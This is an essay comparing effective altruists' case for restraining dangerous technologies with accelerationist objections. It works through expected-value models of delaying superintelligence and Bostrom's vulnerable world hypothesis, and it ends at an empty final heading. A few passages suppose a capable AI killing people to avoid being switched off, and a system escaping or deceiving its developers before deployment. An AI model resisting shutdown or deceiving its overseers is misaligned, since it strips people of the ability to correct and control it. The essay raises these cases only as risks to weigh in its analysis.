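# Effective altruism's case for limits on technology and the accelerationist objection

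## What effective altruists and accelerationists disagree about

Effective altruists and accelerationists disagree about whether people should ever hold back a technology on purpose. Many effective altruists think they should, for the few technologies that could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. Accelerationists answer that this view is driven by fear, that limits let a small, self-appointed group decide for everyone else, and that nobody could enforce them without authoritarian powers. By 2026 the US administration had joined the dispute and was campaigning against effective altruism.

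### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research field whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Much of their work has nothing to do with limiting technology. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, people inspired by it have helped pay for 500 million malaria nets, which save an average of one child's life for about every $5,500 spent. Others campaign against factory farming or prepare for pandemics.

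The argument for restraint comes mostly from effective altruists who accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. If humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live have not been born yet, so an event that cut the future off would be a far greater loss than the deaths it caused directly. Longtermists therefore worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay defending these ideas against their critics, gives a dystopia like the one in Orwell's *1984* as an example of a permanent loss of potential. Since a permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, a longtermist who proposes strong enforcement powers also has to consider the danger that those powers could lead to one.

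People can want limits on AI without being longtermists. As Brennan points out, someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years has reason enough to worry about it, and their disagreement with someone more concerned about climate change is mostly about facts. Effective altruists also don't share a policy. According to *Frequent questions & honest objections*, the movement has no central authority or membership, and not everyone in it focuses on future generations.

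Views on AI vary especially widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the neighbouring rationalist community, wants to pause AI research indefinitely. Other people with similar worries have taken jobs at AI companies, helping to start teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to further human values.

### Effective accelerationism

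Accelerationism here means the view that technology should advance as fast as possible and that restraint usually does more harm than the risks it targets. (Some older political theories have the same name but different aims.) Its best-known form is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced in May 2022. The name is a jab at effective altruism, and Jezos later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

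Two months after the announcement, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (also a pseudonym) set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They start with a hypothesis taken from the physicist Jeremy England, that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture and disperse more energy from its surroundings. They treat life as one result of this tendency and intelligence as another, since intelligent creatures are better at finding energy. Companies and states are, in their view, larger organisms made of many people, and capitalism is a form of intelligence because it moves resources towards whichever organisms make the most use of them. Their goal is therefore to help the "will of the universe" along, towards larger and smarter civilisations, whether or not the minds in them are biological.

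Their case against regulation uses a separate argument from evolutionary biology. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection links the speed of adaptation to variety. In a simple version, suppose that type *i* makes up a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of a population and grows at a constant rate *w<sub>i</sub>*. The population's average growth rate then rises at a speed equal to the variance of the *w<sub>i</sub>*, so it stays the same if every type grows at the same rate. Beff Jezos and bayeslord apply this to companies and technologies, arguing that regulation makes them more alike and so slows progress. They add that regulators see only part of a chaotic system, rely on crude models of it, and pass their mistakes down to everyone below them.

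The physics adds little support to the accelerationist argument. Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticises both camps, objects in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that England's hypothesis is highly speculative, and that even a real tendency of the universe would not determine what anyone ought to do. The evolutionary argument is better, and much of it does not depend on thermodynamics. But selection improves a population because the bad variants die out while the rest survive. Fisher's theorem assumes a surviving population, so it gives no reassurance if one bad variant could destroy the whole population. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether AI could be such a variant.

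Few of e/acc's allies hold the whole theory. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, told the founders in a 2023 audio discussion that he was not sure he counted as a full effective accelerationist, according to a rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). His reasons for supporting acceleration were economic. He thinks stagnation has been the main problem since the 1970s, and that politics turns into a fight over fixed resources when growth stops. His firm, a16z, published his Techno-Optimist Manifesto later in 2023. Similarly, an official can want light rules to stay ahead of a rival country without having any view on entropy.

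Some advocates of progress reject both camps. *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*, an essay on the blog The Roots of Progress, criticizes effective altruists for dwelling on what might go wrong and dismisses e/acc as "memes and vibes". It argues that safety is part of progress and comes from good engineering and sound governance. The founders of e/acc might not object to the emphasis on engineering. Bayeslord has called work on AI reliability valuable, and both founders have repeatedly said that they support alignment research, so long as fear does not become the main guide to innovation.

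### The argument for restraint

Effective altruists put the case in different ways, but its skeleton is short:

1. Some technologies could cause a loss that nobody could ever undo. (Empirical.)
2. People usually make a technology safe by trial and error, and trial and error fails where the first serious error is final. (True by logic; whether a given technology allows such an error is empirical.)
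3. Developers do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe, so they will run larger risks than other people would choose. (Empirical.)
4. Delay can buy safety. (Empirical.)
5. Therefore some restraint on some technologies is justified.

Verdon rejects the first step of the argument, at least for AI. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, at "zero or near zero". If he is right, the argument gives no reason to slow AI down, though it might still apply to an engineered virus.

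It is harder to settle whether trial and error would fail for AI. When an ordinary program malfunctions, its users can switch it off until someone finds the bug. Brennan explains the worry that this would not work with a capable AI whose goals conflict with ours, because it might kill us to avoid being switched off. Accelerationists reply that we learn about a new technology only by building it. That reply is strong if AI systems fail in small ways before they can fail in large ones and developers act on the small failures, but weak if the dangerous behaviour appears only once a system is too powerful for people to stop.

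The premise about developers' incentives is standard in economics. A company that causes a disaster can lose no more than it owns, and most of the victims would be neither its shareholders nor its customers. A developer would die in an extinction too, which gives her a reason for care, but her own death is a tiny part of the loss, and a rival may be about to take the same risk anyway. Accelerationists trust competition more, and many of them want developers to publish advanced AI systems openly so that good systems can outnumber a dangerous one and hold it in check.

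Longtermists want to slow research that makes AI more capable so that research that makes it safe can catch up. This works only if safety research makes progress in the extra time and capabilities research doesn't move to less careful developers. Delay also has its own dangers. Verdon says that "deceleration is the real killer". William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism and a leading longtermist, would not go that far, but he too thinks that technological stagnation could raise the risk of extinction and permanent collapse. So a longtermist can oppose slowing technology in general.

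The numbered steps also leave out an assumption the conclusion depends on, that the safety gained from delay is worth more than the benefits it postpones. Andreessen thinks the opposite is true of AI by a wide margin, because AI could save sick and starving people who will die while they wait. The conclusion is also only that some restraint on some technologies is justified, so an accelerationist could accept it with engineered viruses in mind and still oppose every law about AI.

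### Three objections in one

The accelerationist objection contains three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false. Accelerationists often don't separate them. In the 2023 discussion, for example, Verdon said that slowing things down and seeking control are the same goal.

One accelerationist objection is that fear distorts estimates of risk. Andreessen suggested in the same conversation that the human brain has a circuit for fear and none for optimism, which would lead people to overrate the dangers of change. This is speculative psychology, though it may well be right about some people. It cannot show that any given estimate is too high, because a frightened person can still estimate a risk correctly. To support the objection, a critic would have to show that a particular estimate rests on vivid stories and shrinks when someone checks it against the evidence.

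Accelerationists accuse effective altruists of elitism, objecting to a small group deciding for everyone. Verdon calls such people "hall monitors". Effective altruists concede some of the facts. *Frequent questions & honest objections* cites surveys showing that the movement is still wealthier, more educated and more secular than the general population. The charge doesn't bear on whether the danger is real, since a small group can be right about a danger and still have no business deciding for everyone. Accelerationists face the same charge, because a company that releases a powerful technology without asking anyone also makes a decision for other people. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* says that e/acc puts a "self-selected elite" in charge of humanity's future.

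The last claim is that enforcement needs authoritarian power. Bayeslord traces his alarm to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he read as recommending a global panopticon, predictive policing and world government. How much power enforcement needs depends greatly on the technology. A few inspectors might be enough if only a dozen large factories could make the forbidden thing. But if anyone with a laptop could break a restriction, enforcing it might take intrusive surveillance, even if the evidence of danger was excellent and a large majority had voted for the restriction.

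Only some supporters of restraint take the problem of enforcement seriously. Torres, a critic of effective altruism, also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan cannot see how anyone would enforce it without threatening military intervention.

### What restraint does and does not require

Restraint covers any deliberate limit on developing or using a technology, and the kinds differ a lot in how much force they need. A delay can be as small as one company holding back a product until it finishes testing. A moratorium halts the work for a set time or until certain conditions are met, and either researchers agree to it among themselves or a government imposes it. Licensing allows the work to continue, but only by those who satisfy a regulator. Prohibition forbids the work indefinitely, although a legislature can repeal it later. A sound argument against a worldwide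 prohibition may not apply to a six-month delay, so it matters which kind of restraint an advocate is proposing.

Critics often say that people who want to restrain AI are following the precautionary principle, which Andreessen described as a presumption that anything new is harmful. The principle has weak and strong versions. Under the weak version, scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to put off preventing it. Under strong versions, innovators must show that a technology is safe before they go ahead.

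The argument above needs only the weak version, which asks people not to dismiss a catastrophe merely because nobody has proved that it will happen. The burden of proof stays with whoever wants the restriction. They have to show that the technology could cause an irreversible loss, that delay would help, and that the benefit would outweigh the drawbacks. Some advocates go further and demand a halt to AI until researchers can prove it safe, which applies the strong version to one technology.

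The strong version would rule out work that effective altruists are proud of if it were applied to everything. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people inspired by the movement founded 1DaySooner, which signed up more than 30,000 volunteers for trials in which researchers deliberately infect healthy people to test vaccines faster. A rule that required proof of safety beforehand would have stopped those trials. *Effective altruism in depth* also lists efforts to develop meat grown from animal cells faster. Accelerationists could support both projects without changing their views.

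What remains in dispute is a judgement about particular technologies and particular restrictions. For any one of them, the accelerationist objection turns into three questions:

- Does the argument for restraint depend on fear, or would it survive if everyone were calm?
- Who made the decision, and who could reverse it? A decision has democratic legitimacy when the people subject to it could take part in making it, contest it and reverse it.
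- What would enforcement take?

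## Expected-value estimates of what delay costs and what it buys

Writing the argument for restraint as a calculation is one way to test whether it depends on fear. Someone deciding whether to delay a dangerous technology lists the possible outcomes of each choice, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds the results. The total is the expected value of that choice. A frightened person and a calm one who use the same numbers get the same answer. The calculation can also include what accelerationists most want counted, the deaths of people waiting for a technology that could have saved them.

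### Astronomical waste

The best-known estimate starts from a premise an accelerationist would welcome, that delay prevents good lives from being lived. An advanced civilisation could support people living good lives with the energy from stars that now goes unused. Each year that humanity has not yet settled the surrounding galaxies, the lives that energy could have supported are not lived.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost to delay. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. The energy of one star could power perhaps 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup>, so if simulated people count, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>38</sup> of them at a time. On these figures, each second of delay loses about 10<sup>29</sup>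 potential lives. A lower estimate, which doesn't require that computers can simulate people, assumes ten billion biological humans around each star and still gives a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

Bostrom argues that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should care about safety first and speed hardly at all, even though the losses from delay seem to favour going as fast as possible. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the settled future ran for a billion years at a steady level, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of its value. One extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose the same amount in expectation, so cutting existential risk by one point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

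His conclusion depends on the moral assumptions that the future lives would be worth living, that welfare adds up across people, and that a life doesn't count for much less because it comes later. He also has to assume that humanity would be safe while it waits. Suppose that wars, engineered viruses and everything else apart from the new technology carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Ten years of waiting would then add about one percentage point of risk, as much as the delay was meant to remove, so the longest delay worth accepting would drop from ten million years to ten.

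Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, modeled this trade-off between the danger of launching and the danger of waiting. Binder found it surprisingly easy to identify cases in which a risk of a few percent was a rational gamble for humanity. Binder added that selfish developers who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more than that, which supports the premise about developers' incentives in the argument for restraint.

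### The same sum for people alive now

Many people don't think a merely possible person loses anything by never existing. On a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, and extinction is bad because of what it does to them. Bostrom noted in 2003 that this view gives its holders a reason to hurry, because they want humanity to reach a wonderful future and the people around them to live long enough to see it. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI will lead to deaths is an argument of this kind.

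About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If a new technology would either end all deaths from the day of its launch or kill everyone, delaying it by a year would allow about 60 million deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, so the delay would break even if it cut that risk by 0.75 percentage points.

That figure needs a small correction, because the 60 million survive only if the launch goes well. Call the risk *p*<sub>0</sub> if the launch is today and *p*<sub>1</sub> if it is in a year, and let *m* be the share of people who die in the meantime. Waiting is better if (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) is greater than 1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>. With *m* at 0.75%, the requirements look like this:

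| Risk if launched today | Cut needed to justify a year's wait | Cut as a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
| 5% | 0.72 points | 14% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |

By this estimate, someone who puts the risk near zero, as Verdon does, shouldn't wait a year, because the delay would kill more people than eliminating the risk could save. If the risk is 20%, safety researchers would have to remove only 3% of that risk in a year to make waiting worthwhile. Verdon and a worried effective altruist could therefore disagree completely about delay even if they had the same values and the same tolerance for risk.

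The count is crude because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill children too. If the technology added only ten healthy years to each life, an 80-year-old who died waiting would lose ten years and a child who died in the catastrophe would lose most of a century, so counting each as one death would understate the case for restraint. If the technology stopped ageing, the two would lose about the same. Considering quality of life strengthens the case for speed, since people who survive the delay also spend a year without any other improvements the technology would have brought.

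Real benefits would also arrive gradually, but this does little to reduce the harm from delay. If the death rate falls over twenty years and a delay pushes the whole decline back by one year, the extra deaths still add up to about the number that the full decline would prevent in a year. Delay does less harm if some of the benefits arrive anyway, and a halt to the most powerful AI systems wouldn't stop doctors from using weaker ones.

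### Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) worked out the person-affecting case at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and leaves the interests of possible future generations for another paper. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and objects to the common comparison with Russian roulette.

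In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so a person should accept any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33%.

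The 97% figure comes from comparing launching today with never launching, so it has no bearing on a ten-year delay. It counts against a permanent ban, but only for someone who expects enormous gains in lifespan and gives no weight to future generations.

Delay gets its own model. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate afterwards, and *k* the rate at which safety research shrinks the risk of catastrophe. Expected lifespan is then highest if people wait until the risk has fallen to

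(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *k*)

and launch at that point. If researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, that means a wait of eight months; starting from 50%, it means 9.4 years. If they remove half the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 3% and the waits are 2.6 and 3.9 years. Below the threshold, the best choice is to launch at once. Very slow safety research also favours an early launch, unless the initial risk is extreme, because people would die waiting for an improvement that hardly comes.

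A threshold of 19% means launching with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everybody. Much of that number comes from how Bostrom handles mortality. He sets *m*<sub>0</sub> at 2.5% a year so that average remaining life is 40 years. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population each year, since most people are young and their deaths are decades away. The model therefore overstates deaths during short delays by a factor of about three. Putting 0.8% into the same formula lowers the threshold from 19% to about 6%, which is a little too low for long waits because today's population would age and its death rate would rise. The correction makes a wait of some years look much better than it does in his tables, but it doesn't justify an indefinite moratorium.

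Bostrom tries many variations. People who discount the future by 3% a year wait longer, because centuries of extra life are worth less to them now. People launch sooner if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer. Risk aversion lengthens the waits somewhat.

Another variation puts the pause between finishing the system and deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers can study the finished system and use it to help with the work. In one scenario, artificial general intelligence is five years away and researchers remove 5% of the risk a year until then. Once the system is finished, they cut risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the year after that. The best pause lasts about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and 16 months if it is 50%. If the decision-maker can also choose how fast to develop the system,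 the best policy in both cases is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reach the capability immediately, pause for 16 months, and still deploy 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

The plan depends on that burst of safety progress, which Bostrom has reasons to expect but hasn't measured. It also depends on developers keeping control of a powerful system while they study it. A pause at the end would come too late if the system escaped or deceived them before deployment.

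He is careful about drawing policy from his models, which treat timing as if someone could simply choose it. He lists many ways a real pause might backfire: it could come too early and discredit later warnings, push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or let computer hardware improve in the meantime so that progress resumes explosively. Enforcing a pause might also require a control apparatus that makes a totalitarian future more likely. He finds it relatively attractive for a single leading developer to spend its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up, though he puts current leads at a few months at most. An international prohibition could last much longer, and he worries that it might become permanent if tightly enforced. He also thinks loose enforcement would leave development to the states least willing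 to cooperate.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* angered some of Bostrom's readers. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, took it as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the comments on the forum version, one critic pointed out that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that we are lucky none did. Another commenter replied that most people do put themselves and their living relatives well ahead of distant descendants.

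Both commenters have a point, but there are positions between ignoring future people and counting all 10<sup>29</sup> of them per second. Suppose losing every future generation would be as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today, which is a very modest weight by longtermist standards. Extinction then becomes twice as bad, and the break-even figure for a year's delay falls from 0.75 to about 0.38 percentage points.

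### Jones on growth and extinction

AI could also make people richer, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange. In the first model in his paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a constant yearly chance of ending humanity, and society chooses how long to run it. Society should keep running it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 a person, so the value today is about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, society should stop when that value reaches 10.

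How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then rises slowly and reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer, so society runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wealth cannot raise well-being past a certain ceiling. Society then stops the AI after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, switching the AI off immediately is best in every case.

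In the second model, the danger comes all at once, and Jones works out the largest risk worth taking. The growth rate without AI is 2%.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI gives infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

As the middle column shows, at a γ of 3 even unlimited wealth for everyone isn't worth a 3% chance of extinction. Jones prefers values above 1, in line with much of economics, so for him abundance alone is a weak reason to take large risks. Longer life is a much stronger reason, because the ceiling on the value of wealth doesn't apply to it. An accelerationist using Jones's model should therefore argue from medical advances, such as cancer cures, rather than from economic growth.

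If AI only makes people richer, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero, as a longtermist would expect. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%. The acceptable risk rises because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future gives enormous weight to those extra people. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births and lives twice as long, the acceptable risk is at most 50%.

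But those results also come from comparing AI now with no AI at all. If humanity could have the same gains in lifespan after a twenty-year delay, a planner who cares about the far future would lose very little by waiting. Jones says that he leaves out safety research and that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing.

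Jones's model also gives some support to the charge of elitism. People with low incomes gain more from each extra dollar, so they should be more willing than rich people to gamble on growth. Bostrom reaches a similar result for the old and the sick, who may not live to see a delayed launch. A movement whose members are richer than average might therefore recommend more caution than the world's poor would choose, even if no one in it is frightened or dishonest. This argument assumes that the poor would share in the gains, which neither model guarantees.

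### Whether faster growth can lower total risk

The harms of delay discussed so far are mostly ordinary death and poverty. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that delay can also make extinction more likely, because we already have dangerous technologies.

Suppose existing weapons carry a 0.1% yearly chance of ending civilisation until somebody invents a defence. If the defence takes 100 years, the total risk is about 10%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the defence takes 50 years and the total risk is about 5%. Growth also makes people richer, so another dollar of consumption matters less to them, staying alive matters more, and they spend more on safety. Existential risk might then rise and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, and faster growth would bring the safe period closer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*,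 conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

This seems right to me as an answer to people who want to stop technology in general, but it settles much less about AI.

Goff (2025) explains the model by distinguishing state risks, which last as long as a society stays at a given level of technology, from transition risks, which come with a new invention and disappear once the technology is established. Faster technological progress shortens exposure to a state risk. But if superintelligence carries a 10% chance of catastrophe at launch, the risk is the same whether it launches in 2030 or 2040, unless somebody uses the extra decade to make it safer.

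Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit the claim in the abstract of their 2024 version to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all technology evenly. They allow that speed can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration adds to the danger directly. People who worry about AI think both exceptions apply. They also think AI is advancing faster than the work that would make it safe, so the acceleration isn't even. *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, nevertheless uses the model to suggest that moving faster may be safer.

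Other critics doubt that wealth leads to safety. According to a forum summary of his *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the early version of the model treats consumption as the source of danger, although new technology is a more plausible cause of the worst risks. In the forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on the first draft added that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Aschenbrenner's own early draft includes a case in which catastrophe is unavoidable because danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less.

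Toby Ord, another philosopher who studies existential risk, raises a more basic doubt in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagines humanity skipping a year, so that every later stage of its history comes a year sooner. If something like an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, people lose a year at today's level and gain one at the highest level they ever reach. That could be an enormous gain. But if humanity's own technology causes the end, the end also comes a year sooner, and people lose a year without gaining another. Ord concludes that we know too little about how humanity might end to assume that general progress is good for the long run. He would rather change which kinds of progress come first.

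### Objections to the arithmetic

Many people distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by a vast number of lives, and Bostrom's 2003 paper gives them good reason to. He writes that even the slightest effect on humanity's chance of settling the galaxies matters more than any effect on when it does so. With 10<sup>38</sup> lives at stake each century, a project with a one in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of success would be worth a billion billion lives. But an opponent could reply that the same project has a one in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of causing a permanent tyranny. Nobody can tell which of these probabilities is larger, so the calculation doesn't help decide whether to go ahead.

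The objection defeats any case for restraint that rests on minute probabilities, but it has little force against the calculation that counts only people alive now, which uses 8 billion lives and risks of several percent. People take a 5% chance of death seriously in medicine. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a billion, however, only the vast number of possible future people could justify a delay, and the objection would succeed.

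Invented precision is a more serious problem. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", yet in one of his cases the choice between them decides whether society runs the AI for 40 years or switches it off today. Houlden later found a programming error in the extension, and the corrected code produced pauses in some cases where waiting is best. Bostrom also advises readers not to fixate on his specific numbers, which is sensible because his tables give waiting times to a tenth of a year.

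It helps to calculate the level of risk at which a decision would change. Nobody knows that the risk is 12%, but a person can ask whether she believes it is above or below that level. In his second model, Jones calculates the risk worth accepting and leaves the reader to judge whether AI is more dangerous than that. This method relies less on made-up numbers, but it still uses them for γ and the expected gains in lifespan.

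None of the models contains evidence that delay reduces risk. Bostrom assumes a rate of safety progress and calculates the consequences. A real pause might not achieve that rate, so an advocate of delay has to say who would stop, what they would do with the time and what would happen elsewhere. An accelerationist who expects the gains from speed to reach the people now dying has to be equally specific.

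### The inputs that decide the answer

For someone who counts only people alive now, a year's delay can't save more lives than it loses if the risk is below about 0.75%, even if the delay makes the technology perfectly safe. This assumes the technology would end all deaths, and the threshold is lower if its medical benefits are smaller. If the risk is between roughly 5% and 20%, the decision depends on whether a year of work would remove enough of it (about a seventh at 5%, a thirtieth at 20%) and on whether the delay would hold back medicine or only the most dangerous systems.

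Giving weight to future generations makes delay much easier to justify, as long as the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe and other dangers don't build up faster in the meantime. The value of extra wealth matters less than either side tends to assume, unless γ is close to 1. Fear isn't an input to the calculation, although it could distort the estimates people put in.

An expected-value calculation also can't determine who should choose its inputs, and an 80-year-old with cancer might reasonably choose a different launch date from a healthy student. Enforcement counts only as another risk in the calculation. If a lasting prohibition needed powers that carried a 2% chance of permanent tyranny, an advocate would have to subtract about two percentage points from its safety gain.

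## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis and the defensive alternative

Critics who expect restraint to end in tyranny can cite Bostrom, a leading longtermist. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the paper that alarmed bayeslord, he argues that surviving a discovery that made mass destruction easy could require constant surveillance of every person on Earth and a world authority that could overrule governments.

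### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can draw balls but can't put them back, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example of this luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. But when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that making a bomb would be hard. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

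Szilard could not have kept that secret for long. Telling other physicists why they should stop publishing would spread the idea, but few would stop without a reason. If President Roosevelt then banned nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery on their own. Once the first cities had burned, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and execute people on the spot for having the wrong materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

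Enforcement in the story becomes brutal even if nobody is power-hungry, because the materials are in every house. The fuel for real bombs comes from a fairly small number of plants and reactors, which inspectors can watch.

### The hypothesis

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

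- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably stop an individual or a small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

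Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from such a loss, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology threatened extinction.

A world could be vulnerable in four ways:

| Type | Where the danger comes from | Bostrom's example |
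|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | Nuclear arsenals that reward whoever strikes first |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people each gain from doing a little damage | Global warming several times more severe than ours |
| 0 | Everyone thinks the technology is worth using, and everyone is wrong | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

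For type 1, how easy an attack is matters only in combination with how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a virus that killed billions, civilisation would probably not last long.

Bomb designers have come close to the kind of mistake Type 0 describes, although that type sounds the most far-fetched. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Scientists had relied on similar calculations before the first nuclear test, in 1945, to show that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

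### Four responses

Restricting technological development is one of four ways Bostrom considers to make a vulnerable world safe. He rejects a general halt because he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up a few especially dangerous lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium more cheaply. But people can only give up technologies they recognise as dangerous, and others will often develop those technologies anyway.

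Another approach is to change people's motives, but this achieves surprisingly little for type 1 dangers. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether the next dangerous technology would need one such person to cause a catastrophe, a hundred, or ten thousand. Halving their number prevents the catastrophe only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. If the uncertainty covers five powers of ten, the chance of this is about 6%, because a factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten.

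That leaves much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance. Policing would deal with lone attackers, and governance with states that have reasons to strike first or to pollute. Some dangers would need both. If one person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, every country would have to watch its citizens, including countries that didn't want to. Bostrom compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

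Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can speak to the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only in places that already have enough sensors, which include most buildings. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output.

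It isn't clear that even this would work in the cases meant to justify it. Bostrom thinks the apocalyptic residual may include more than one person in a million, and one in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If each could destroy a city, catching 99.9% of them would still leave eight ruined cities, which civilisation could survive. But if any one of them could end civilisation, the system could miss no more than about one attacker in 76,000 if it were to have a 90% chance of stopping them all. False alarms would be common too. Software that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag eight million people, or a thousand for every real attacker. Bostrom guesses that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

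### What Bostrom recommends

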